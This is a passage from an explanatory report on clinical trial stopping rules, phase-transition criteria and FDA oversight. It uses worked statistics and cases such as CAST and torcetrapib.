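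The sponsor may object that the first half was unlucky. Sponsors usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug works as well as they assume. Under that assumption, θ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so the second half should add 1.40 to the final z. The expected final z is then 1.75, which is 0.21 short of 1.96, and the chance of success is 38.6%.

Whether the trial looks hopeless therefore depends on the treatment effect assumed. If the planned effect were real, a z of 0.5 or less at halfway would still occur in about 7% of trials, so such a result is evidence against the planned effect but does not rule it out. The choice of assumption can determine whether a drug's trials continue, as in 2019, when Biogen stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab for futility.

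Proschan and colleagues describe a common rule that favours the sponsor. The committee considers stopping if conditional power under the planned effect falls below a threshold, typically 10% to 15%. In the example, conditional power would fall to 10% only if patients on the drug were doing worse than those on placebo, at a z of about −0.5. With a 10% threshold, the chance of missing a drug that works as planned rises only from 20% to at most 22.2%, however often the committee looks.

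Another approach, predictive power, averages conditional power over many possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data. In the textbook's example of a diet trial, researchers expected the diet to lower blood pressure by 2 points, but the difference was only 1 point with about 39% of the data in. Predictive power fell from 66% at the start to 38%. By the formula above, conditional power would be 21% if the trend continued and 76% if the true effect were 2 points.

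A committee may also have good reason to let a trial with poor prospects finish. A large trial that ends without a significant result can still show that the treatment has no useful effect, which may keep doctors from using it. Proschan and colleagues would call a trial doomed only if a negative result is both likely and uninformative.

Many sponsors now set futility boundaries with a beta-spending function, which divides the permitted chance of missing a real effect (beta) among the analyses, as alpha spending does for false positives. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, and found that the choice of function can change a trial's outcome. The trial compared treatments by the hazard ratio, which is the rate of relapse or death on the new treatment divided by the rate on the other, so a lower ratio favours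 the new treatment. Two-thirds of the way through an O'Brien-Fleming design, the ratio was 0.87, just below the futility boundary of 0.88, and the trial continued. Under a Pocock design, which needed 838 patients rather than 702 and so had more events by that stage, the ratio was 0.88, above the boundary of 0.85, and the trial stopped.

### Why harm needs less proof

A trial can use the same boundary in both directions, which means it needs as much evidence to show that a drug increases deaths as to show that it reduces them. Lan and DeMets argued in 1983 that this makes little sense when the comparison is with placebo. The committee needs only enough evidence to conclude that patients should stop taking the drug, which can be less than it would take to prove harm. The Greenberg Report had already stated in 1967 that a trial should not continue just to establish harm.

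The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If a committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to very large numbers of patients. If it wrongly stops for harm, the sponsor loses a drug that might have worked, but patients can still have the existing treatment. Stopping for harm also cannot increase the rate at which useless drugs pass as effective, so a looser harm boundary uses none of the alpha set aside for benefit.

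The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats reduce deaths after a heart attack. Its spending function resembled O'Brien-Fleming but was less strict at the start, according to DeMets and Lan. The drugs proved harmful, and the trial stopped early with less than 10% of the expected events. A full O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z-score above 6 at that point, far more evidence than should be needed to protect participants.

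Many harms have no stopping boundary. The main endpoint has one because the sponsor chose that endpoint in advance, but a drug can also damage the liver or cause strokes, and nobody can write a rule for every possible harm. Committees have to rely on judgment in these cases. The Coronary Drug Project, for example, stopped some of its treatments because of side effects, without a significant difference in the main endpoint.

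### Binding and non-binding rules

DeMets and Lan describe stopping boundaries as useful guides rather than absolute rules. In their example, a drug delays the onset of AIDS by enough to cross its boundary, but patients taking it are dying at a higher rate, so stopping for benefit would be a mistake. A committee may also stop a trial before it reaches any boundary, for instance because another trial has settled the question, but the sponsor then cannot claim a significant result.

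A committee can always ignore a benefit boundary without raising the false-positive rate, because continuing can only turn a positive result into a negative one. Lan, DeMets and a colleague proposed a way to recover the alpha (the allowed false-positive rate) used at earlier looks. The statistician treats the earlier boundaries as if they had been infinitely high, so that no trial could have crossed them, and adds the recovered alpha to later looks.

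A futility boundary lowers a trial's false-positive rate if the trial always stops when it crosses the boundary, because some useless drugs look bad at an interim analysis but would finish with a significant result by luck. The designers can use this reduction to make the benefit boundary slightly easier to reach. A futility rule that the design relies on in this way is binding, and if the sponsor continues the trial after crossing the boundary, the true false-positive rate is higher than the protocol states. With a non-binding rule, the designers calculate the benefit boundary as if the futility rule did not exist. The committee can then overrule it without raising the false-positive rate above the stated level, but the benefit boundary is slightly harder to reach.

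The reduction in the false-positive rate from binding futility rules can be small. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* simulated trials with several stages and a final one-sided cut-off of 0.025. Binding futility rules lowered the false-positive rate to 0.0224, and adding a Haybittle-Peto rule for benefit raised it only to 0.0225. Most sponsors therefore give up little by choosing non-binding rules, which let them continue a trial when early results are disappointing but the case for the drug is still reasonable.

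### Does early stopping exaggerate the benefit?

Stopping boundaries limit how often a useless drug passes, but they do not make the measured benefit accurate. The estimate moves above and below the true effect during a trial, and a committee stops for benefit when the estimate is high, so part of the measured benefit is likely to be due to chance.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, tried to measure the exaggeration. They collected trials that had stopped early for benefit and looked for systematic reviews of the same questions. Reviewers who could not see the results then picked the other trials similar enough to compare. The final set had 91 stopped trials and 424 others, covering 63 questions. For each trial, the researchers took the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment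 divided by the risk without it.

On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

The gap was larger in trials that stopped with fewer events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever the endpoint counted). The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had a stopping rule planned in advance, most often O'Brien-Fleming. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a rule made no significant difference to the gap. They advised sponsors to adopt rules that require a large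 number of events before a trial can stop.

*JAMA*, which had published the study, printed four critical letters that July under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that the trials had been grouped by their results. They compared this to moving patients who do well into a trial's treatment arm afterwards. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that among unbiased trials of the same drug, those that happen to show the largest effects are the most likely to stop early. They argued that the average over all trials is close to correct, and that leaving out the stopped ones would create a bias. Several of the critics work for firms that design or analyse such trials, but their argument can be checked.

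Suppose the drug in the earlier trial with 80% power works exactly as well as planned, and the committee looks once, at half the data, with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary of 2.96. About 16% of such trials stop at that look, and on average they overstate the drug's effect by 76%. The other 84% continue to the end and understate it by about 7% on average. Over all the trials, the average estimate is only 6% too high.

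Goodman and colleagues are right about the average, and the first comparison by Bassler and colleagues overstates the problem, because the trials that continue err in the opposite direction. But a doctor who reads about a single trial that stopped early should expect a sizeable exaggeration. Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials on the same question, including the stopped ones. This largely answers the objection about selection, and the ratio was still 0.85. At that ratio, a true 20% cut in risk would look like a 32% cut.

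Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, questioned whether some of the stopped trials had been matched with comparable ones. For trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, the stopped trials had treated patients after surgery, while two of the three comparison trials had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread. The three also defended early stopping itself. One trial, which added radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, stopped recruiting after only 90 patients who could be evaluated. After five years, 26% of patients who had both treatments were alive, compared with none of those who had chemotherapy alone. With a benefit that large, an imprecise estimate would be a poor reason to keep assigning patients to chemotherapy alone. In their reply, Bassler's group noted that the exaggeration of benefit in trials of cancer and blood diseases, with a ratio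 of 0.75, was close to that in the whole study.

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to overstate benefit, but noted that statisticians have methods to correct the estimate, though researchers seldom use them. They argued that when lives are at stake, a modest, correctable error should have little influence on the decision to stop. If long-term results matter more and continuing is unlikely to harm participants irreversibly, they would accept very strict boundaries for benefit, or none. Bassler's group replied that doctors will keep reading inflated estimates until researchers publish corrected ones. They considered it ethically problematic to stop with fewer than about 500 events when accurate estimates matter, for example because other treatments exist or the new one has serious side effects.

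## What decides whether a drug moves from Phase I to II to III?

In most cases the sponsor decides. A regulator can stop a trial that is unsafe or badly designed, but no general rule requires a drug to reach a particular result in Phase II before Phase III begins. Sponsors therefore write their own rules. Some of these are as exact as a stopping boundary, but a sponsor can usually change them if it dislikes the result. It has much less freedom in the pivotal trial, whose results it has to defend to FDA.

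### Phase I: the 3+3 rule

Phase I trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients, because many of these drugs are too toxic for healthy volunteers. Doctors generally assume that a higher dose works better and does more harm, so they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They count dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects that the protocol classes as too severe to accept.

The usual method is the 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a book chapter from a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Doctors treat three patients at a low starting dose, entering them at least a week apart, and then follow a fixed rule:

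- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
- If one has, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has one.
- If two or more patients at a dose have one, escalation stops, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

If p is the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at some dose, the chance of moving up from it is

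(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is affected, multiplied by the chance that none of the next three is.

| True rate of serious toxicity | No cases in the first three | One case, then none | Chance of raising the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 91% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49% |
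| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17% |

Some trials publish the odds of moving to a higher dose. *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, which combined a thyroid cancer drug with rising doses of radioactive iodine, gives a more than 95% chance of raising the dose if the true rate of dose-limiting side effects is 5%, and a less than 5% chance if it is 70%.

With so few patients, the rule can pass harmful doses and reject tolerable ones. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients has a one in six chance of passing. If a trial has five doses that each seriously harm only 10% of patients, the chance of all five passing is 0.906⁵, or 61%, so about four in ten such trials would stop too early. The rule also selects less toxic doses than many cancer doctors would. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* finds that it selects doses with a toxicity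 rate of roughly 17% to 26%, while *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* gives 30% as a common target.

Newer designs start from a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity. In the continual reassessment method, a statistician draws a curve before the trial that relates dose to the probability of toxicity. After each group of patients, the statistician updates the whole curve using the results at every dose so far, whereas the 3+3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. The next group receives the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. In model-assisted designs, which are newer still, statisticians do the calculations in advance and give doctors a simple table. In the best-known one, with a target of 30%, doctors raise the dose if fewer than about 24% of the patients treated at it have had a dose-limiting toxicity, and lower it if more than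 about 36% have.

These methods usually find the right dose more often, but they need simulations before the trial, and the continual reassessment method also needs a statistician after every group of patients. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* reports that the 3+3 design remains the mainstream choice because it is simple. Anyone at the hospital can check whether the trial has followed it.

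All of these rules are for choosing a dose. They do not determine whether the drug should move to Phase II, and a drug can complete Phase I without any sign that it works.

### Phase II: Simon's two-stage design

Many Phase II cancer trials have no comparison group, because tumours seldom shrink without treatment. Researchers measure the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. In 1989 the statistician Richard Simon proposed a design that lets researchers drop a useless drug after only a few patients. They choose one response rate too low to justify further study and a higher one that would make the drug promising. They also choose how often they are willing to pursue a drug with the low rate or drop one with the high rate.

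*Phase I/II trial of BMS-986,205 and nivolumab as first line therapy* describes a liver cancer trial in which these rates were 5% and 25%. The protocol called for nine patients at the maximum tolerated dose, six of them carried over from Phase I. The trial would stop if none of the nine responded and otherwise enroll eight more. The treatment would deserve further study if at least three of the 17 responded and it was acceptably safe.

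If the true response rate is 5%, the chance that none of nine patients responds is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If it is 25%, the chance is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%. The same arithmetic for the full design gives these results:

| True response rate | Stops after 9 patients | Finishes but fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.0% | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 81.2% |

A trial of a drug with a 5% response rate would need 12 patients on average instead of 17. Many designs would keep the errors within the same limits, and *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains that Simon's "optimal" design is the one with the smallest average number of patients when the drug is uninteresting. It also notes that the design never stops early for success. Patients lose nothing when eight more of them receive a drug that works, and the extra results make the estimate more precise.

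The estimate is still very imprecise. Three responses among 17 patients is a rate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 43%, which includes both the rate that would make the drug worthless and the rate that would make it promising. *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials* describes a pass as the result that extends the study to Phase III. A sponsor that went straight to a trial of several hundred patients on the basis of three responses would be taking a large risk, which the design cannot measure.

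### Go, consider or stop

Larger Phase II trials compare the drug with a placebo and measure the size of the benefit. The sponsor needs to judge that benefit against what it hoped for, which many companies write down in a target product profile. The profile summarizes the patients the drug is for, the benefit it should give and the side effects that would be acceptable, usually in comparison with treatments already on sale.

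Lalonde and colleagues (2007), in *Model-based drug development*, proposed judging a drug's benefit against two values. The target value is the benefit the company wants, and the lower reference value is the least that would make the drug worth developing. The trial result is then classed as go, consider or stop. In a common version, the sponsor goes ahead if the data make it at least 80% likely that the drug beats the lower value and more than 10% likely that it reaches the target. It stops if the drug is less than 10% likely to reach the target and the case for beating the lower value is also weak. It discusses any other result before deciding.

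Suppose a company wants its blood-pressure drug to lower systolic pressure by 10 points more than placebo, and would accept no less than 6. If the standard error of the Phase II result is 2.5 points, a measured difference above 8.1 means go and one below 6.8 means stop. The probabilities of each decision are:

| True effect | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 78% | 12% | 10% |
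| 6 points | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| None | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The "consider" zone exists because a small trial may be unable to rule out either that the drug is good or that it is poor. With 50% more patients, the zone in this example would shrink from 1.3 points to about 0.3.

*A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making* applies the same idea to trials that compare several tuberculosis treatments at once. Before the trial, the designers set a target, a minimum, and the highest acceptable risks of dropping a good treatment and of advancing a poor one. Writing down the two risks makes the sponsor's priorities explicit. A company with many drugs and little money may prefer to risk dropping a good one, while a patient group with no existing treatment would probably prefer to risk advancing a poor one.

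Sponsors also estimate a probability of success, the chance that Phase III will produce a significant result given what Phase II has shown. It differs from power, which assumes that the planned effect is real. If Phase II measured a benefit d with a standard error s₂, and Phase III will have a standard error s₃, the probability is

Φ((d − 1.96s₃) / √(s₂² + s₃²))

As before, Φ(x) is the probability that chance alone gives a z-score below x. Suppose a painkiller improved scores by 8 points in Phase II, with a standard error of 4. To have 90% power for an 8-point benefit, Phase III needs a standard error of about 2.5. The formula gives a 75% probability of success, which is lower than 90% because the true benefit may well be less than 8 points. Even 75% is probably too high, because sponsors mostly take forward drugs that did well in Phase II, and some of those were lucky. Trials stopped early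 tend to exaggerate benefits for the same reason.

Combining a trial's data with records of how the disease normally progresses may improve go/no-go decisions when patients are scarce. *Bayesian modeling and simulation to inform rare disease drug development early decision-making* tested this approach in simulations of short trials in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of boys. It outperformed an ordinary significance test for every trial design. But the simulations covered only 20 trials of each design, and the advantage depends on how well the older records match the new patients.

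### How often drugs pass

The FDA's public guide gives rough shares of drugs that pass each phase. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives more recent figures, drawn from its company Citeline's database for 2014 to 2023, in which most failures occur at different phases than in the FDA guide.

| Step | FDA's guide | Citeline, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to II | About 70% | 47% |
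| Phase II to III | About 33% | 28% |
| Phase III to application | 25–30% | 55% |
| Application to approval | Not given | 92% |

Multiplying Citeline's four rates gives 6.7%, or about one approval for every 15 drugs that enter Phase I. Chancellor (2024), a consultant at Citeline, compares this with the widely quoted 10.4% that researchers calculated from the same database in 2014. The decline may have paused. IQVIA (2026), a data company, reports that success rates held steady in 2025, though development took as long as it had at any point in the past decade.

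Large companies appear to do better. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) divided the number of new drugs approved between 2006 and 2022 by the number that had entered Phase I. They avoided phase-by-phase rates, which they consider biased. The average for 18 leading companies was 14.3%, and individual companies ranged from 8% to 23%. The two methods count different things, so part of the gap may be unrelated to how well the companies perform.

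Phase II is the hardest step in Citeline's data, as expected for the first phase that seriously tests whether a drug works. The Phase III figure is better evidence about sponsors' own criteria, because sponsors had judged all of these drugs worth a large and expensive trial, and 45% of them went no further. The rates also reflect business decisions. A company may drop a promising drug because it has run out of money or a competitor got there first, and it may continue with a weak one because it has no other drugs to develop.

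### Criteria that the company can change

Sponsors keep most of their go/no-go criteria private. If they published them, competitors would learn what results they hope for, and investors would have a reason to sell if the drug fell short. AI developers are more open in this one respect, since they publish their capability thresholds.

Companies sometimes publish their criteria in a journal. *Oral docetaxel plus encequidar* gives a rule for deciding whether to develop a pill version of a chemotherapy drug that patients normally receive by drip. Simulations had to show that at least one regimen, with doses of no more than 600 milligrams, had a better than 80% chance of delivering at least as much drug to the body as the drip. The rule is precise, but because it was published alongside the result, outsiders can't check from the paper whether the rule came first.

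A sponsor can also set aside its own result. The baxdrostat trial HALO failed, but the drug went into Phase III anyway, based on the BrigHTN trial and an after-the-fact explanation of HALO's failure. A fixed rule requiring success in every Phase II trial would have ended development of a drug that the FDA has since approved. This is the best argument for leaving the choice to the company, which was risking its own money, while an ethics board and a protocol still protected patients in the next trial. But a sponsor with a worthless drug can explain a failed trial just as easily, and may sincerely believe its explanation.

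### What the regulator can enforce

FDA can place a drug trial on clinical hold, which prevents a new trial from giving anyone the drug. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, an ongoing trial must stop recruiting, and its patients are expected to come off the drug unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) describes FDA's advice on a trial as "solely advisory" unless there is a hold order. FDA can also terminate its permission to test a drug, and eCFR's *Termination* then requires the sponsor to end every trial under that permission. Before terminating, FDA generally tries informal discussion or a hold, and it normally has to let the sponsor respond.

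FDA can put a trial on hold for more reasons as a drug advances. At every phase, it can stop a trial that exposes people to unreasonable and significant risk. In Phase II or III, it can also stop one that is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". FDA left this ground out for Phase I when it wrote the rules in 1987. Disappointing Phase II results are not in themselves a ground for a hold. FDA can insist that a Phase III trial of a doubtful drug be safe and able to show whether the drug works, but it has little power to block the trial just because it expects the drug to fail.

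Between Phase II and Phase III, sponsors usually meet FDA to discuss the evidence so far and the design of the pivotal trials. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, recommends that sponsors present their plan for proving that the drug works no later than this End-of-Phase 2 meeting. Sponsors can ignore FDA's advice, but few have much to gain by doing so because FDA later decides whether to approve the drug.

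A sponsor that wants a firmer commitment can ask for a Special Protocol Assessment, a written agreement on the design of a pivotal trial. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains that the agreement covers critical elements such as who may join, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. The review takes 45 days, and FDA does not accept requests for trials that have already begun. If FDA and the sponsor cannot agree, the sponsor may start the trial anyway.

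Once the trial is under way, the agreement binds FDA and the sponsor. They can change it only if both agree in writing, or if the head of the responsible FDA division identifies what FDA's 2002 guidance called "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*, FDA had made more than 1,000 such agreements since 1997 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them.

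One of the exceptions was ANCHOR, a trial of Amarin's purified fish oil. FDA had agreed to judge the drug by the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, assuming that lowering them would prevent heart attacks. Other trials then cast doubt on that assumption, and FDA withdrew the agreement in 2013, after ANCHOR had met its endpoint. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each withdrawal makes the agreements less valuable, especially when the trial is complete or nearly so. But if FDA had kept the agreement, it would have had to accept lower triglycerides as proof of benefit after it had stopped believing they were. Even an agreement that stands does not guarantee approval. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that a revision of the programme could play down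 the idea that it produces an "agreement" at all.

Trial registration makes part of the plan public, but it doesn't cover the sponsor's go/no-go criteria. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug trials after Phase I to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and the entry has to name the primary endpoint. Many leading medical journals refuse to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before anyone enrolled. Registration doesn't prevent sponsors from changing the endpoint, which is known as outcome switching, but the registry keeps every earlier version of an entry with its date, so readers can see the change.

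Pre-specification constrains sponsors most at the endpoint of the pivotal trial. Sponsors can amend a protocol during a trial, and HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department to speed up drug testing, notes that they do not always have to wait for FDA's response. It cites a study in which 45% of amendments were at least partly avoidable. But FDA can still find the results unpersuasive. Its guidance on protocol agreements warns that claims without a pre-specified objective, and without a correction for testing several claims at once, are unlikely to appear on the drug's label. The label determines what the company may advertise, so a change of endpoint that FDA rejects can defeat much of the trial's purpose. FDA also has some discretion to be lenient, as it showed by approving aducanumab on disputed evidence.

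### Trials that include the decision in their design

Some sponsors remove the pause between phases to save time. A seamless Phase II/III trial, a type of adaptive design, starts with several doses and a placebo group, drops the weaker doses at an interim analysis, and continues with the best one. The final analysis includes patients from both stages.

Picking the best dose partway through a trial raises the chance of a false positive, as repeated looks at the data do. Suppose a trial has two doses and a placebo, in equal groups, and halfway through it keeps whichever dose is ahead. If neither dose works and the statistician applies the usual cut-off at the end, the chance of a false positive in the drug's favour is about 4% instead of 2.5%. This happens because the chosen dose was ahead partly by luck, and the final analysis still includes its first-half results. Designers correct for this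 by using a stricter cut-off or by combining the two halves in a way that allows for the selection.

A seamless trial also changes who controls the go/no-go decision. In separate trials, company managers can see the full Phase II results and revise their expectations before designing Phase III. In a seamless trial, they have to write the rule for choosing a dose before the trial starts, and a monitoring committee often applies it because the sponsor should stay blind to results by arm. The criterion, which would otherwise be private, becomes part of a protocol that FDA and the ethics boards have read. Sponsors gain speed but lose flexibility, which may be why separate phases survive. A company that has finished a separate Phase II can take time to study the side effects, or sell the drug.

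The international guideline for these trials, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), or E20, is still a draft. ICH members endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025. *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes its definition of an adaptive design, which requires changes to be "prospectively planned". According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the draft applies to confirmatory trials, which are meant to prove that a drug works, and also discusses Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier knowledge.

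Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies welcomed most of the guideline but objected to having to justify an adaptive design, arguing that ordinary designs need less justification. A reason for the difference is that an adaptive trial gives someone access to results while there is still time to act on them. ICH did not include E20 among the guidelines it finalized in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, and scheduled its next assembly for November.

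### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would now be one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) described the change as the latest of several steps by Trump administration officials to speed up access to medical products.

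The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than its announcement suggested. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs reached the market that way. The consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills* also doubts that the shift will have much effect, and says the two officials gave no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA leaders expressed concern about how the agency had made and announced the policy.

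One reason to run two trials is that a useless drug is much less likely to succeed in both. It has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo in one trial, and a 0.06% chance in two. How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs in Phase III are useless. The figures in the table are for trials with 90% power.

| Share of drugs that really work | Successes that are false, one trial | Successes that are false, two trials |
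|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

A single trial is fairly safe if half of the drugs tested work, but if only one in ten does, a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. A single trial with a much stricter cut-off could give as much protection as two, but it would still be subject to any flaw in its design or conduct, which a separate second trial might not share.

FDA's June 2026 draft guidance takes account of this. It warns that the usual cut-off may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, for example because nobody understands the disease well. It offers two main routes to approval on one trial. In the first, the sponsor adds strong confirmatory evidence, usually from well-controlled trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. In the second, the trial itself must be highly persuasive, typically with an endpoint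 such as death or irreversible harm, supportive results on other pre-specified endpoints and in most subgroups, and very little missing data. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft makes one trial the default but leaves sponsors free to run more.

On the second route, the early-phase results that justified starting the pivotal trial may also serve as the confirmatory evidence. A Phase II trial that once mainly informed the company's private decision can then become part of the public case for approval. This gives sponsors more reason to run Phase II carefully, but also to present its results favourably. The FDA advises sponsors to settle the plan with the agency before the single trial begins, which limits their scope for favourable presentation if they follow the advice.

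FDA has also moved to lower some requirements. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a February draft for individualised treatments, which may have too few patients for an ordinary trial. In December 2025 the agency proposed fewer animal studies for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of biological drugs. Under the health department's plan for early trials, sponsors must submit only what is needed to protect participants before Phase I, which FDA expects to save 6 to 12 months. A pilot programme described by FDA lets approved research institutions help sponsors prepare their applications, and FDA reviews the parts as they arrive. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on early-phase IND studies for solid tumors* reports further draft advice under the same plan, covering first trials in people with solid tumours.

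## Do these rules bind sponsors in practice?

Sponsors usually follow their data monitoring committee when it reports that a drug is killing patients, and they have trouble changing a pivotal trial's endpoint without the regulator noticing. The rules constrain sponsors much less when they want to end a trial to save money, revive a failed drug, or leave results unpublished. A committee's main strength is that it sees the results first, but when a sponsor resists, a regulator, a government funder or a public insurer has to apply the pressure.

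### Two trials that ended because of deaths

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats, and those who do are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. In the 1980s doctors began prescribing encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress these beats, and widely assumed that this would save lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test that assumption for both drugs and a third, moricizine.

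*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* is an insider account by DeMets and Friedman, who both helped write a 1993 account of the trial's monitoring. The plan was to enrol 4,400 patients. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. The primary endpoint was death from a disturbed heart rhythm.

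The committee first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had planned a one-sided test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The committee asked for 2.5%, the same standard of proof as an ordinary two-sided test, although this cut the trial's power from 90% to about 85%. It also added a boundary for harm. The members called it advisory because they did not want it to bind them, and they did not expect to need it.

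| Meeting | Sudden deaths, drug against placebo | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 19 against 3 (all drugs) | No recommendation |
| April 1989 | 33 against 9 (encainide and flecainide) | Drop both drugs |
| April 1991 | 12 against 3 (moricizine, first two weeks) | Continue for three months |
| July 1991 | 15 against 3 (moricizine, first two weeks) | End the trial |

In September 1988 the committee saw the two arms labelled only X and Y, and it chose not to find out which was the drug. The 22 deaths reported by then were about 5% of the number expected by the end, and the trial was meant to test long-term use. The difference in deaths between the arms had already crossed the advisory boundary for harm. But hospitals had not yet reported every death, and the complete count for that date, 22 in one arm and 10 in the other, did not cross it. Including the late reports lowers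 the z-score from about 3.4 to 2.1. If the committee had stopped the trial at once, it might have had to defend advice that its own data no longer supported. Because it waited, patients went on taking two harmful drugs for another seven months.

A committee's first job is to protect the participants, and many statisticians think it should not blind itself in this way. At FDA's 2001 public meeting on monitoring committees, the statistician Thomas Fleming said that colleagues he had asked about their worst frustrations as members often named proposals to keep the committee blind.

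The centre that handled CAST's data checked the totals every month, and in late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap between the groups had widened. Institute staff saw unblinded tables on 13 February. The committee saw them in a conference call on 2 March and asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search the hospitals for unreported deaths. When the committee met in April, the complete data had crossed the boundary. Its recommendation reached the institute that day, the investigators the next day, and the public soon after. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The 42 sudden deaths were about 10% of the 425 the designers had first expected, and 14% of their later estimate of 300.

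The committee let the moricizine part of the trial continue because that drug had caused few deaths and its results were slightly favourable. It also asked for a design change. In the first trial, everyone had taken active drugs during the try-out period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in those weeks. The second trial randomly assigned some patients to placebo for the first two weeks, and this comparison revealed the harm. In April 1991 the count had not crossed the stopping boundary, and the members voted to continue. Three months later the difference between the groups was significant, and the chance of eventually showing a benefit had fallen below 10%.

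The monitoring committee prompted the early stop in CAST, helped by a boundary it had added itself. But the sponsor was a government institute with no drug to sell, so it had no commercial reason to resist stopping. Torcetrapib is a harder test because Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomised 15,067 patients to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

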